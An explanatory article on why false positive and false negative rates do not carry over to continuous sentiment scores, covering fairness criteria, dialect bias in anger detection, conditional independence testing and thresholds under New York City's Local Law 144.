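# Why false positive and false negative rates do not carry over to continuous sentiment scores

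## What do error rates count, and what is a sentiment score?

Sentiment analysis automatically estimates how positive or negative a text is, or how strongly it expresses an emotion such as anger. Companies apply it to product reviews, social media posts and transcripts of customer service calls. Some systems return a label such as "positive" or "negative", others return a number called a sentiment score, and many return both.

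A fairness test of such a system compares its output across groups of people, such as women and men, or speakers of two dialects. The best-known tests come from research on classifiers, programs that sort each case into one of a few classes. According to *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020), researchers first proposed the main fairness measures for binary classification, where the prediction and the truth are each either yes or no.

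### Counting mistakes in two groups

Suppose a classifier labels 200 texts as positive or negative, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Human readers have judged the same texts, and their verdict serves as the reference label, the truth against which an auditor checks each prediction. In each group the readers found 50 texts positive and 50 negative. A confusion matrix counts how often each prediction coincides with each reference label:

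| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (positive text, positive prediction) | 40 | 45 |
| False negatives (positive text, negative prediction) | 10 | 5 |
| False positives (negative text, positive prediction) | 5 | 15 |
| True negatives (negative text, negative prediction) | 45 | 35 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, which is (40 + 45) / 100 = 85% for group A and (45 + 35) / 100 = 80% for group B. An auditor who checked only accuracy would report a gap of five percentage points and might well think it tolerable.

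The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative cases that a classifier calls positive. It is 5 / 50 = 10% for group A and 15 / 50 = 30% for group B. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly positive cases that a classifier calls negative. It is 10 / 50 = 20% for group A and 5 / 50 = 10% for group B. The classifier is thus three times as likely to mistake a complaint for praise if it comes from group B, and twice as likely to mistake praise for a complaint if it comes from group A. Accuracy hides these differences because it combines both kinds of mistake, and the totals are similar, with 15 for group A and 20 for group B.

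Each rate has its own denominator. The 15 false positives in group B count against the 50 negative texts, and the 50 positive texts play no part. *Classification*, a chapter in the 2023 textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, expresses this as the probability of an event given a condition. With Ŷ for the predicted label, Y for the reference label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative:

- Accuracy = P(Ŷ = Y)
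- FPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0)
- FNR = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1)

In statistics, "positive" refers to the class a classifier is meant to detect, even when that class is undesirable, as when a bank predicts loan defaults. *Classification* notes that this reversal often causes confusion. Sentiment analysis adds to the confusion because "positive" also has its everyday sense of favourable. A false positive is a complaint labelled as praise if the classifier is meant to detect favourable texts, but a calm text labelled as angry if it is meant to detect anger.

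### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria, but most are versions of three. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, write them with S for the score or prediction, A for the attribute that records which group a case belongs to, and Y for the true value. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar | means "given". When S and Y are classes, an auditor can estimate all three criteria from one confusion matrix per group, and the example above fails every one of them:

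| Criterion | In symbols | Measure for a yes-or-no classifier | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | S ⊥ A | Share of cases predicted positive | 45% | 60% |
| Separation | S ⊥ A \| Y | FPR; FNR | 10%; 20% | 30%; 10% |
| Sufficiency | Y ⊥ A \| S | Share of positive predictions that are right; share of negative predictions that are right | 89%; 82% | 75%; 88% |

Independence requires the score to have the same distribution in every group. For a classifier, this means that each group receives positive labels at the same rate, which most authors call demographic parity or statistical parity. The criterion does not use the true value, so it can be checked without reference labels, but this is also its main weakness. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, give a loan example. If 40 of 60 people in one group would repay and 20 of 40 in another, a flawless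 predictor approves 67% of the first group and 50% of the second, which violates demographic parity. A careless predictor can satisfy it, as in the example in *Classification* of a company that picks applicants at the same overall rate from two groups, but diligently from one and haphazardly from the other.

Separation requires the score to have the same distribution in every group among cases with the same true value. Binary classification has only two true values, so separation means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. This is called equalized odds, or "error rate balance" in some papers. A weaker version, equality of opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates, which is equivalent to equal false negative rates.

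Critics of separation observe that when groups differ in their share of positive cases, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, and equalizing them can make predictions worse for some people. Defenders usually reply that error rates show whom the mistakes harm, and that publishing them gives developers a reason to collect better data. This reply does not address a harder problem, which is that Y itself may be biased. If the people who supplied the reference labels tended to hear anger in one group's ordinary speech, a classifier could match their labels equally well in both groups and still be unfair.

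Sufficiency reverses the condition by requiring that, among cases with the same score, the true value has the same distribution in every group. For a classifier, this means a positive label must be correct equally often in every group, and so must a negative label. Statisticians call these two rates the positive and negative predictive values. In the example, a positive label is correct 89% of the time for group A and 75% for group B. Calibration within groups is a closely related condition that also requires each score to equal the average true value of the cases in each group that receive it.

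An auditor cannot always require a classifier to pass all three tests. del Barrio and colleagues prove, for instance, that if groups differ in their share of positive cases, a binary classifier whose predictions carry any information about the truth cannot satisfy both independence and separation. In the two-group example, both shares are 50%, so a perfect classifier would have passed all three tests.

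### Three different numbers with one name

A sentiment score may be a rated intensity, a classifier's probability or a signed index. All three appear as decimals between fixed limits, so they are easy to confuse.

A rated intensity estimates how positive or negative human readers would find a text. In *SemEval-2018 Task 1*, Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2018) ran a competition in which systems predicted the valence of tweets, meaning how positive or negative the writer's state of mind was, from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). People use rating scales inconsistently, so the organisers produced the reference scores with best–worst scaling instead of asking for numerical ratings. They showed annotators four tweets at a time and asked which was the most positive and which the least. A tweet's raw score is the proportion of times annotators picked it as most positive minus the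 proportion of times they picked it as least positive, and the organisers rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1. For example, if annotators pick a tweet as most positive in 50% of its appearances and as least positive in 10%, its raw score is 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, which becomes 0.7 when that scale is mapped onto 0 to 1.

The English valence scores were reliable. When Mohammad and colleagues split the annotations into random halves and computed scores from each half, the two sets correlated at 0.92. For a separate classification task, they divided the same range by hand into seven classes, from "very negative" to "very positive". On the continuous task, they ranked systems by the correlation between predicted and human scores.

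Competitions still use ratings of this kind, though the scale varies. *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026) asked systems to predict the valence expressed towards a particular thing, such as the food in a restaurant review, on a scale from 1 to 9 with 5 as neutral. The reference score is the mean of five annotators' ratings, and a system's error is its distance from that mean, combined with its error on a second scale for excitement. *NCL-BU at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026), by one competing team, gives examples. Food that was "absolutely amazing" has a valence of 8.50, "i love this macbook" has 7.10, food that was "just average" has 5.00, and staff who were "so horrible" have 1.33. A classifier would put the first two in the same class and lose the 1.4-point difference between them.

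A classifier's probability instead indicates how confident the system is that the text belongs to the positive class. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sentiment service in its Azure cloud returns confidence scores for positive, neutral and negative that add up to 1. A probability of 0.9 for positive does not mean that the text is very positive. Microsoft's *Transparency note for Sentiment Analysis* warns users that the size of the score "does not reflect the intensity of the sentiment".

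Two invented reviews show the difference between probability and strength. "Good kettle, works fine" is mild but clearly positive, so a classifier might reasonably give it 0.97. "The happiest week of my life, in the worst hotel I have ever paid for" is far more intense but mixed, so it might reasonably get 0.55. Emphatic texts are often easy to classify, which is probably why people readily treat the probability as a measure of strength.

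A signed index runs from −1 to 1, with the sign giving the direction. A typical example is the score from VADER, a free tool that works from a word list. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* explains that the program adds up the valence scores of the words in a sentence, adjusted by a set of rules, and scales the total to fit that range. The result is neither a probability nor a reader's rating of the whole sentence. Because it is based on a sum, strong praise and strong blame can cancel out, giving a score near zero, just as a sentence with no feeling would. Google Cloud's reference page for *SentimentAnalysisResult* describes a score on the same range and a separate "magnitude", which starts at 0, has no upper limit and measures the amount of sentiment regardless of direction.

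An auditor can therefore learn very little from a score of 0.62 without knowing what kind of score it is. As a valence in the 2018 competition, it places a tweet somewhat above the middle of the range. As a probability, it means the system rates "positive" as only moderately more likely than not. As a signed index, it is well into the positive range and would become 0.81 if rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The kind of score also affects the ground truth, which is a human rating for an intensity score but usually a yes-or-no label for a class probability.

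### Texts about a group and texts by a group

Treating women and men alike can mean that the system gives the same scores to texts *about* women and men, or that it is equally accurate on texts *by* women and men.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, compared the scores that systems gave to texts about different groups. Their test set, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, contains sentences such as "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry". Two texts that differ only in the word that signals the group form a counterfactual pair. Nobody had to rate the sentences, because Kiritchenko and Mohammad hypothesized that the emotion is equally intense in both, so any consistent difference in score would come from the system. Such differences tend to be small on average. For example, *Datasets for Fairness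 in Language Models* (2025) reports gaps of about 0.04 between female- and male-coded sentences and 0.03 between European and African-American names. Kiritchenko and Mohammad state that they did not examine accuracy on texts written by different groups.

That second question needs reference labels, because groups may really differ in what they write. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied tweets from Los Angeles in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and in General American English. Across 2.7 million tweets, predictions of anger were more common in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). This correlation alone could reflect a fault in the models or a difference in what people were posting about. The researchers therefore had annotators judge 875 tweets, and relied only on African American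 annotators fluent in AAVE for tweets with many features of the dialect. Measured against these labels, SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, had a false positive rate for anger of 25% on General American English and 60% on AAVE.

Dorn and colleagues call their labels "silver" instead of the usual "gold" because the panel had only three annotators from inside the dialect community. Still, a gap of 35 points is hard to attribute to a few disputed tweets. The annotators graded each emotion from 1 (none) to 3 (strong), so the researchers had to convert the grades to yes or no before they could count false positives. They counted an emotion as present if both annotators of a tweet gave it a 2 or either gave it a 3.

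A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other. It might give the same score to both sentences in every pair about men and women, yet label sentences in a dialect as angry when speakers of that dialect hear no anger in them. Microsoft cautions that its service may be less accurate on dialects that were scarce in its training data, and advises against automatically basing employees' bonuses on the sentiment of their conversations with customers.

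Kiritchenko and Mohammad mention a customer support system that puts a call from an angry man ahead of one from an equally angry woman. Suppose the system gives every complaint an anger score between 0 and 1, and staff answer the highest first. If the scores run slightly low for women, women wait longer. If they run high for speakers of a dialect, those customers move up the queue, but they may also reach an employee who has been told to expect hostility. Because staff go by the scores themselves, a customer at 0.71 goes ahead of one at 0.69, and no one labels either of them "angry" or "not angry".

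## Why are false positive and false negative rates undefined for a continuous score?

Calling a text a false positive requires two yes-or-no facts, that the classifier put it in the positive class and that it belongs in the negative class. Suppose a system gives a customer's message an anger score of 0.71 and human readers rate it 0.64. Neither score assigns the message to a class, so an auditor can see that the system's score is 0.07 too high but has no false positive or false negative to count.

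The denominators are also missing, because a message with a reference score of 0.64 is neither a truly negative text nor a truly positive one. Other fairness measures have the same problem. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) gives formulas for equal opportunity, statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity with binary outputs, and each formula uses only the counts of true and false positives and negatives. None of them can be calculated when the predictions and reference scores are both continuous.

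Accuracy, P(S = Y), is still defined for continuous scores, because a prediction can equal the truth whether both are classes or both are numbers. But if errors vary continuously, the chance that an error is exactly zero is zero, just as the chance that someone is exactly 1.7 metres tall is zero. P(S = Y) is therefore 0 for excellent and useless systems alike, unless a system reproduces some reference scores perfectly. It is also 0 in every group, so almost any system would pass a test for equal accuracy.

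Computers store rounded scores, so exact matches occur, but how often depends mainly on the number of decimals. If a system's errors are spread evenly between −0.10 and 0.10, about 1 score in 20 will match at two decimals and 1 in 200 at three. Ranking systems by exact matches can also put a worse system above a better one. A system that is always 0.01 too high has an accuracy of 0%, while one that is right half the time and off by 0.50 the rest of the time has an accuracy of 50%.

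An auditor can replace the false positive and false negative rates with the shares of texts that the system overestimates and underestimates, but these shares do not reflect the size of the errors. If the system overestimates half the texts in each group, by 0.01 in one group and by 0.30 in the other, the two groups have the same share of overestimates despite the much larger errors in the second. Binary classifiers do not have this problem because every false positive is the same error, a 1 where there should be a 0.

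### Two numbers or a whole function

In the binary case, FPR and FNR do more than summarise the errors. Within one group, four probabilities describe everything a classifier does given the truth:

- P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) = FPR, and P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0) = 1 − FPR
- P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1) = FNR, and P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) = 1 − FNR

The FPR and FNR therefore determine the whole distribution of the prediction given the truth. If both rates are the same in two groups, the distributions are too, which is what separation requires. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who introduced equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, state this equivalence as a lemma, using the true positive rate instead of the FNR.

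With k classes, the same description takes k(k − 1) numbers per group, because each true class has its own distribution over k possible predictions, and the last probability in each follows from the others. That makes 2 numbers for two classes, 42 for the seven valence classes of the 2018 competition, and 10,100 for scores from 0 to 1 with two decimals. For a continuous score, the description is a function:

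F(s | y, a) = P(S ≤ s | Y = y, A = a)

Separation requires the probability that a text with true value y receives a score of at most s to be the same in every group, for every s and every y. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) similarly observe in *Local Law 144* that, with continuous outputs, independence changes from a single condition to one condition for each threshold.

Two numbers cannot fully describe the errors in a continuous score. Suppose that every text from group A with a true valence of 0.60 receives a score of 0.60, while half of the group B texts with that valence receive 0.40 and half receive 0.80. The average score is 0.60 in both groups, but every score is correct for A and off by 0.20 for B. This cannot happen with yes-or-no predictions, because the average of a set of zeros and ones is the share of ones, which determines the whole distribution. According to *Separation-Utility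 Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026), some methods for enforcing separation equalise only averages and similar summaries, mostly because they were designed for binary classification, where that is enough.

*Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) suggests a weaker condition for regression (predicting continuous values), requiring that groups have the same average score at each true value, and perhaps the same variance. Checking the variance would expose the problem in the example but could miss other differences. Suppose that in one group, one text in ten scores 0.30 too low and the rest score 0.03 too high, while in another, half the texts score 0.10 too low and half score 0.10 too high. The two groups have almost the same mean and variance.

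The definition of separation also applies to continuous scores. Hardt and colleagues wrote it as a statement of conditional independence, which they describe as applying in "any space, including binary, multi-class, continuous or structured settings". But the false positive and false negative rates, which express the definition when there are two classes, do not carry over.

However, exact separation is often impossible. In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) studied a simple linear model in which both the input feature and the true value depend on the group. They prove that if at least one of the model's two noise terms is not normally distributed, no linear predictor that gives the feature any weight can satisfy separation. Adding randomness to the predictions can restore separation, but the same text could then receive a different score each time. A similar limit applies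 to classifiers. Exact separation is therefore a poor requirement for a sentiment system, and it is more useful for an auditor to estimate how far the system departs from it.

Advocates defend separation by pointing out that a perfect predictor always satisfies it. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* argues that this defence has less force in regression, and sentiment ratings seem to support this. Even in the 2018 competition, where the human annotations were reliable, a second panel of annotators would not have reproduced the reference scores exactly.

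### Too few texts at each true value

Estimating F takes far more data than filling in a confusion matrix. Dorn and colleagues had 875 annotated tweets, which would leave about 219 for estimating each error rate if they were spread evenly over two groups and two true classes. If they were instead spread evenly over reference scores with two decimals, each group would have about four tweets at each true value. With three decimals, most true values would have no tweets from at least one group. Xi and Yu (2025) point out in *FairReweighing* that the same value might not occur twice in the data.

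The auditor therefore has to use neighbouring values, assuming that texts rated 0.63 and 0.65 are informative about texts rated 0.64. In practice this means modelling a probability density. Steinberg and colleagues explain that the auditor must either assume a mathematical form for the density or estimate it numerically.

The answer then depends on the model used for the estimate. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) used several variants of one estimation method to estimate how far 22 prediction models on each of three datasets departed from separation. Three variants based on ordinary logistic regression and close relatives ranked the prediction models almost identically. A more flexible variant, which can fit curved patterns, often disagreed with them. Its ranking correlated with the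 ordinary logistic regression ranking at 0.89 for predictions of law students' grades, 0.12 for crime levels and −0.40 for insurance costs, where models that looked fairer by one variant tended to look less fair by the other. None of the three tasks involves sentiment, but a continuous reference score for sentiment also requires a model for the estimate.

### What Shah and Peters proved

Even a large gap in a sample might be due to chance, so auditors use statistical tests. A test's level is the highest rate of false alarms the auditor will accept (often 5%), and its power is the probability that it detects a real violation. For a binary classifier, auditors routinely run one test for a difference between the groups' false positive rates and another for their false negative rates.

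Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no useful test of this kind exists when the true value is continuous, unless the auditor makes further assumptions. If a test keeps false alarms to 5% under every continuous distribution that satisfies separation, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting any violation, regardless of the violation's size or the number of texts collected. The auditor would do just as well to ignore the texts and raise an alarm at random 5% of the time. The theorem covers conditional independence in general, and Shah and Peters note that this includes the comparison of two groups. The theorem requires only the variable held fixed, here the true value, to be continuous. If the true value takes just two values, the auditor can run a separate test at each one.

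The proof relies on hiding information in distant decimals. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a digit in the thirtieth decimal place. In a version adapted to sentiment scores, the thirtieth decimal of every reference score is even for group A and odd for group B. Anyone with the exact reference score can then tell the group, so knowing the group adds nothing and separation holds automatically, even if the system scores texts from group B 0.2 too high. An auditor who cannot use the thirtieth decimal sees the same data as they would without the hidden digit, when the same system violates separation. A test that rarely raises a false alarm in the first case will therefore rarely detect the violation in the second.

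Nobody believes that ratings of anger hide such digits, so an auditor can assume smoothness, meaning that a system treats texts rated 0.61 and 0.62 in nearly the same way. This assumption is reasonable for sentiment, and the theorem does not make unfair treatment undetectable. But any verdict on separation with continuous reference scores rests partly on this assumption about the data, which the auditor should state. Comparing false positive rates requires no such assumption.

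*Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) shows that, under smoothness assumptions, tests that sort the continuous variable into bins work but need a lot of data. To halve the smallest difference between two false positive rates that a test can reliably detect, an auditor needs about four times as many texts. The paper's formulas imply about six times as many when the true value is continuous and the other two variables are discrete, and about eleven times as many when all three are continuous and moderately smooth. A sentiment audit with continuous scores and two groups combines features of these two cases.

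The width of the bins also matters. Suppose one bin holds all texts with a true valence between 0.5 and 0.7, and most of group B's texts are near the top. A fair system will give group B higher scores within that bin, and the test may raise a false alarm. Narrower bins reduce this risk but hold fewer texts. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, found that collecting more data can make false alarms harder to control, so the bins have to shrink as the sample grows.

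Kim and colleagues proved that the difficulty of testing depends on how often the same reference score recurs, whether or not the score is formally continuous. Rounding the stored scores therefore doesn't by itself avoid the problem the theorem describes. If nearly every text has its own score, the power of a valid test barely exceeds its false-alarm rate. Scores rounded to two decimals do recur across thousands of texts, and an auditor can run a valid test on them by shuffling the group labels among texts that share a reference score.

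Tests for continuous data remain imperfect. One popular family often raises too many false alarms, which He and colleagues traced to errors in estimating how each variable depends on the one held fixed. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) presents a newer test that is much less sensitive to such errors, including on real fairness tasks, but it still needs assumptions.

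### What an auditor can compute in each case

The available statistics depend on the form of the output and the form of the truth:

| Output | Truth | What an auditor can compute for each group | What separation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes or no | Accuracy, FPR and FNR | Equal FPR and equal FNR |
| Yes or no | Continuous | Share of texts labelled positive at each level of the reference score | Equal shares at every level; testing needs a smoothness assumption |
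| Yes or no | Missing | Share of texts labelled positive | Impossible to check |
| Continuous | Yes or no | Distribution of scores among truly positive and truly negative texts; FPR and FNR at each threshold | Equal FPR and equal FNR at every threshold |
| Continuous | Continuous | Size and direction of errors; distribution of scores at each true value, from a model | Equal distributions at every true value; testing needs a smoothness assumption |
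| Continuous | Missing | Distribution of scores; score differences within counterfactual pairs | Impossible to check |

A smoothness assumption is needed when the true value is continuous, even if the output is yes or no. In practice, true labels are often unavailable. For example, Filippi and colleagues did not assume access to them when analysing New York City's rules for auditing hiring software, so they compared only the outcomes of different groups.

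No single statistic has replaced FPR and FNR when both the prediction and the true value are continuous. *FairMT* (2025) lists four criteria in common use. The first compares the groups' distributions of predictions, and the second compares their average errors. The third compares the groups' predictions separately for cases above and below a threshold on the true value. The fourth sorts predictions into bins and applies equalized odds to the bins.

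Most classifiers also compute a continuous score before they assign a label, and nobody doubts that they have error rates. This is the fourth row of the table. Suppose a system estimates the probability that a review is favourable, and readers have marked each review as favourable (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). For any threshold t, the rates are:

- FPR(t) = P(S > t | Y = 0)
- FNR(t) = P(S ≤ t | Y = 1)

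Both error rates are well defined at a threshold t because the truth is still a class. Hardt and colleagues give the example of credit scores, where the score is continuous but the borrower either defaults or does not. They note that if a score satisfies separation, so does every classifier that applies a threshold to it. The reverse holds only if the rates are equal at every threshold, since groups with equal rates at 0.5 may differ at 0.7. As t varies, the two rates trace out the whole distribution of scores for each true class. So even with a binary outcome, an auditor has two curves per group instead of two numbers. Measures such as the AUC (area under the curve) condense these curves.

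The condition Y = 0 has no meaning for the angry customer's message until somebody divides the readers' ratings into classes. If the auditor cuts both the scores and the ratings at 0.5, the prediction of 0.71 for a message rated 0.64 is a true positive, but it becomes a false positive if the auditor cuts both at 0.7.

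## Can the scores be cut at a threshold and treated as classes?

An auditor can cut both the sentiment scores and the human ratings at a threshold, such as 0.5, and then compute a confusion matrix and every measure based on it, including false positive and false negative rates.

There is a good case for cutting the scores, because many of them end in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a complaint goes to a supervisor. Cutting the ratings also removes the statistical difficulties of a continuous truth. Error rates are easy to explain to a manager or a court, and the software already exists. Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025) note in *General procedure to measure fairness in regression problems* that the free toolkit AI Fairness 360 offers more than 70 fairness measures for classification, while such toolkits offer little for regression. Dorn and colleagues relied on a threshold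 to compare false positive rates for anger across dialects.

### What a cut does to errors

The cost is that the size of an error no longer counts. Here are four texts, with both the ratings and the scores cut at 0.5:

| Human rating | System's score | Error | Result after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | False positive |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | False positive |
| 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.38 | Correct |
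| 0.95 | 0.52 | −0.43 | Correct |

The first text counts as a mistake although it has the smallest error of the four, while the last two count as correct with errors about twenty times as large. Two groups could therefore have the same false positive rate even if every false positive in one group resembles the first text and every false positive in the other resembles the second.

A cut can also produce different error rates for groups that the system treats identically. Suppose a system scores every text 0.05 too high, whoever wrote it. In group A the human ratings are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, and in group B from 0.3 to 0.7. With a cut at 0.5, the false positives are the texts rated between 0.45 and 0.5. They make up 0.05 / 0.4 = 12.5% of the truly negative texts in group A, but 0.05 / 0.2 = 25% of those in group B. The false positive rate is twice as high for group B because a larger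 share of its negative texts lie close to the cut.

This system satisfies separation exactly, since its score depends only on the rating. But separation guarantees equal error rates at every threshold only when the truth is a class from the start, not when the auditor creates the classes by cutting a continuous rating. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues mention a closely related problem, which statisticians call inframarginality, in which differences in the make-up of the groups directly affect measures based on a threshold.

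The gap between 12.5% and 25% matters if the 0.5 threshold is used to make decisions. If a company sends every message that scores above 0.5 to a supervisor, messages from customers in group B are sent there by mistake twice as often. But if the auditor picked 0.5 because it is a round number, the gap depends on the auditor's choice as much as on the system.

### The favoured group can change with the cut

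The same dependence appears when an auditor has no human ratings and compares only how often each group's scores exceed the cut. Suppose an employer uses a system that scores the enthusiasm of applicants' written answers from 0 to 1. Both groups' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.1 in group A and 0.2 in group B. (About 1% of group B's scores would fall outside the scale, too few to affect the result.) The share of a group above a cut t is 1 − Φ((t − 0.5) / σ), where σ is the group's standard deviation and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

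| Cut | Group A above the cut | Group B above the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 16% |

At 0.7, the cut is two standard deviations above the mean for group A but only one for group B, so a much larger share of group B scores above it. At 0.3, a larger share of group A scores above the cut, and at 0.5 the shares are equal. Three auditors who each tested one of these cuts would therefore reach different conclusions about the same scores.

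To rule this out, the shares have to match at every threshold z:

P(S > z | A = a) = P(S > z | A = b) for all z

This is the independence criterion. To calculate error rates, the auditor also has to choose a threshold for the ratings, which can differ from the threshold for the scores.

### New York's rule for scored job applicants

New York City had to choose a single threshold when it began to regulate hiring software. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021, prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. A score counts as such a tool's output if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The enthusiasm score above would probably qualify.

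Where a tool selects or rejects applicants, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. A tool that only scores applicants has no selection rate, so the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had to define a substitute. Its first draft, in September 2022, compared the groups' average scores. A second draft that December instead compared the share of each group above the median, and the department kept that approach in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A group's "scoring rate" is the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants, and its "impact ratio" is that rate divided by the scoring rate of the highest-scoring group.

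The department illustrates the calculation with an invented score for "culture fit". In the example, 54.3% of the 92 men and 44.7% of the 76 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 44.7 / 54.3 = 0.82. The auditor must repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women.

The median works as a threshold on any scale, and a few extreme scores hardly affect it. But using it assumes that the employer takes forward half of all applicants. In the enthusiasm example, with groups of equal size, the overall median is 0.5 and the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. If the employer interviews only applicants who score above 0.7, about 9% of the total, group B gets seven interviews for every one group A gets, and the impact ratio for group A is 0.14.

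Filippi and colleagues made this criticism when the second draft appeared, using a similar pair of normal distributions. In another of their examples, the lower halves of the two groups' scores are identical, but the upper halves centre on 70 out of 100 for one group and 80 for the other. The groups barely differ at the median, and the disadvantage appears only as an employer becomes more selective.

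They proposed two alternatives that use every possible cut. Both start from the impact ratio R(p) that a group would have if the employer rejected a proportion p of all applicants:

- The area under the curve is the average of R(p) over all values of p.
- The probability of a fair outcome is the share of values of p for which R(p) is at least 0.8.

The 0.8 figure comes from the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US regulators apply to selection rates. In the enthusiasm example, group A would score about 0.76 on the first measure and 0.63 on the second. The second result means the ratio falls below 0.8 whenever the employer advances fewer than about 37% of applicants.

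Both measures weight all rejection rates equally unless the auditor specifies otherwise, so an employer who rejects 5% counts as much as one who rejects 95%. Filippi and colleagues allow for weights that reflect how selective the employer is likely to be, and expect these to improve the measures considerably. They suggest a pass mark of 0.8 for both measures, but concede that no method of choosing a pass mark is perfect.

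They then tested the median on real data from a recruitment company, covering 77,460 candidates. The company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and divided the candidates at a score of 50. Each model was checked for gender and for ethnicity, which gave 20 comparisons between the impact ratio at the median and the ratio at the company's cut. In 16 of them, both ratios led to the same verdict under the four-fifths rule. In three, the ratio fell below 0.8 for some group only at the company's cut, and in one, only at the median.

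All four disagreements concerned ethnicity. In one, the ratios for Black candidates were close, at 0.800 and 0.786, but in the other three the ratios differed by 0.10 to 0.11. With one model, for instance, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut that decided their applications. The median was therefore a fair but not reliable guide to this company's decisions, and 50 may be an easy case, because a company that accepted only the top tenth would be setting its cut much further from the median.

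All the authors worked for Holistic AI, a London firm that audits AI systems and so had a commercial interest in what the city required of auditors. Readers can check the theoretical objection without having to trust the authors, using the shares in the enthusiasm example. But the count of four in 20 comes from a single company's data.

The city's rule and the proposed alternatives are tests of independence, so they compare outcomes and do not measure errors. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's early operation, calls the audits "disparate impact" audits because they cover only that type of bias.

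The law and the rule were still in place in 2026. NYC DCWP's official page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still lists both. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of such tools in the city's own workforce, uses the 2021 law's definition of them. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert from November, described the department's enforcement as increasingly aggressive across its work and advised companies to inventory their automated employment tools. A low impact ratio does not itself breach Local Law 144. According to NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

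### Sentiment ratings in two or three classes

Researchers who study sentiment systems have often cut the ratings into classes before they consider fairness. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and analysed 22 fairness measures from them. Of the 16 measures that compared groups of texts, 13 used predicted labels, typically to calculate false positive rates, false negative rates or their complements. The other six measures, which were based on counterfactual pairs or sets, all used a classifier's class probabilities.

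Czarnowska and colleagues trained two sentiment models on tweets from the 2018 competition, starting from its seven valence classes. For the first model, they merged the positive classes into one and the negative classes into another, and discarded the neutral tweets. For the second, they kept neutral as a third class. The two-class model reached 90% accuracy and the three-class model 73%. Part of that difference probably comes from discarding the neutral tweets, which lay closest to the boundary between positive and negative and were the hardest to classify.

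With three classes, no single class is the "positive" one, so an auditor cannot count false positives or false negatives directly. The usual solution is one-versus-rest, in which the auditor treats each class c in turn as positive and merges the other two as negative.

- FPR for class c = P(Ŷ = c | Y ≠ c)
- FNR for class c = P(Ŷ ≠ c | Y = c)

Treating each of the three classes in turn as the one to detect gives six rates per group instead of two. It also discards the order of the classes. When the class to detect is "positive", a neutral text labelled positive and a negative text labelled positive both count as false positives. The rates for the other two classes only partly separate these cases, because each rate also combines two kinds of mistake.

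Czarnowska and colleagues tested both models on short sentences made by inserting names or terms for different groups into templates such as "I like {person}". Measures based on probabilities detected differences that measures based on labels missed. This happened with terms for the sex a person was assigned at birth in the two-class model, and with typically female and male names in the three-class model. According to a significance test on the three-class model's probabilities, a difference this consistent between the names would have about a 3 in a million chance of occurring if the model treated them alike.

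The templates express obvious feelings, so most sentences are probably far from the boundary between classes, where a small shift in probability doesn't change the label. The shift therefore doesn't affect a company that uses only the labels and handles only clear-cut texts. But it could change the label of an ambiguous text, and it affects anyone who uses the score itself, for example to rank messages.

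In the two-class model, comparing error rates showed that the problem with sentences mentioning cisgender people was confined to positive sentences. False negative rates differed markedly for these sentences, but false positive rates did not differ. Comparing all the probabilities together would not have shown this. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend using at least one measure of each kind.

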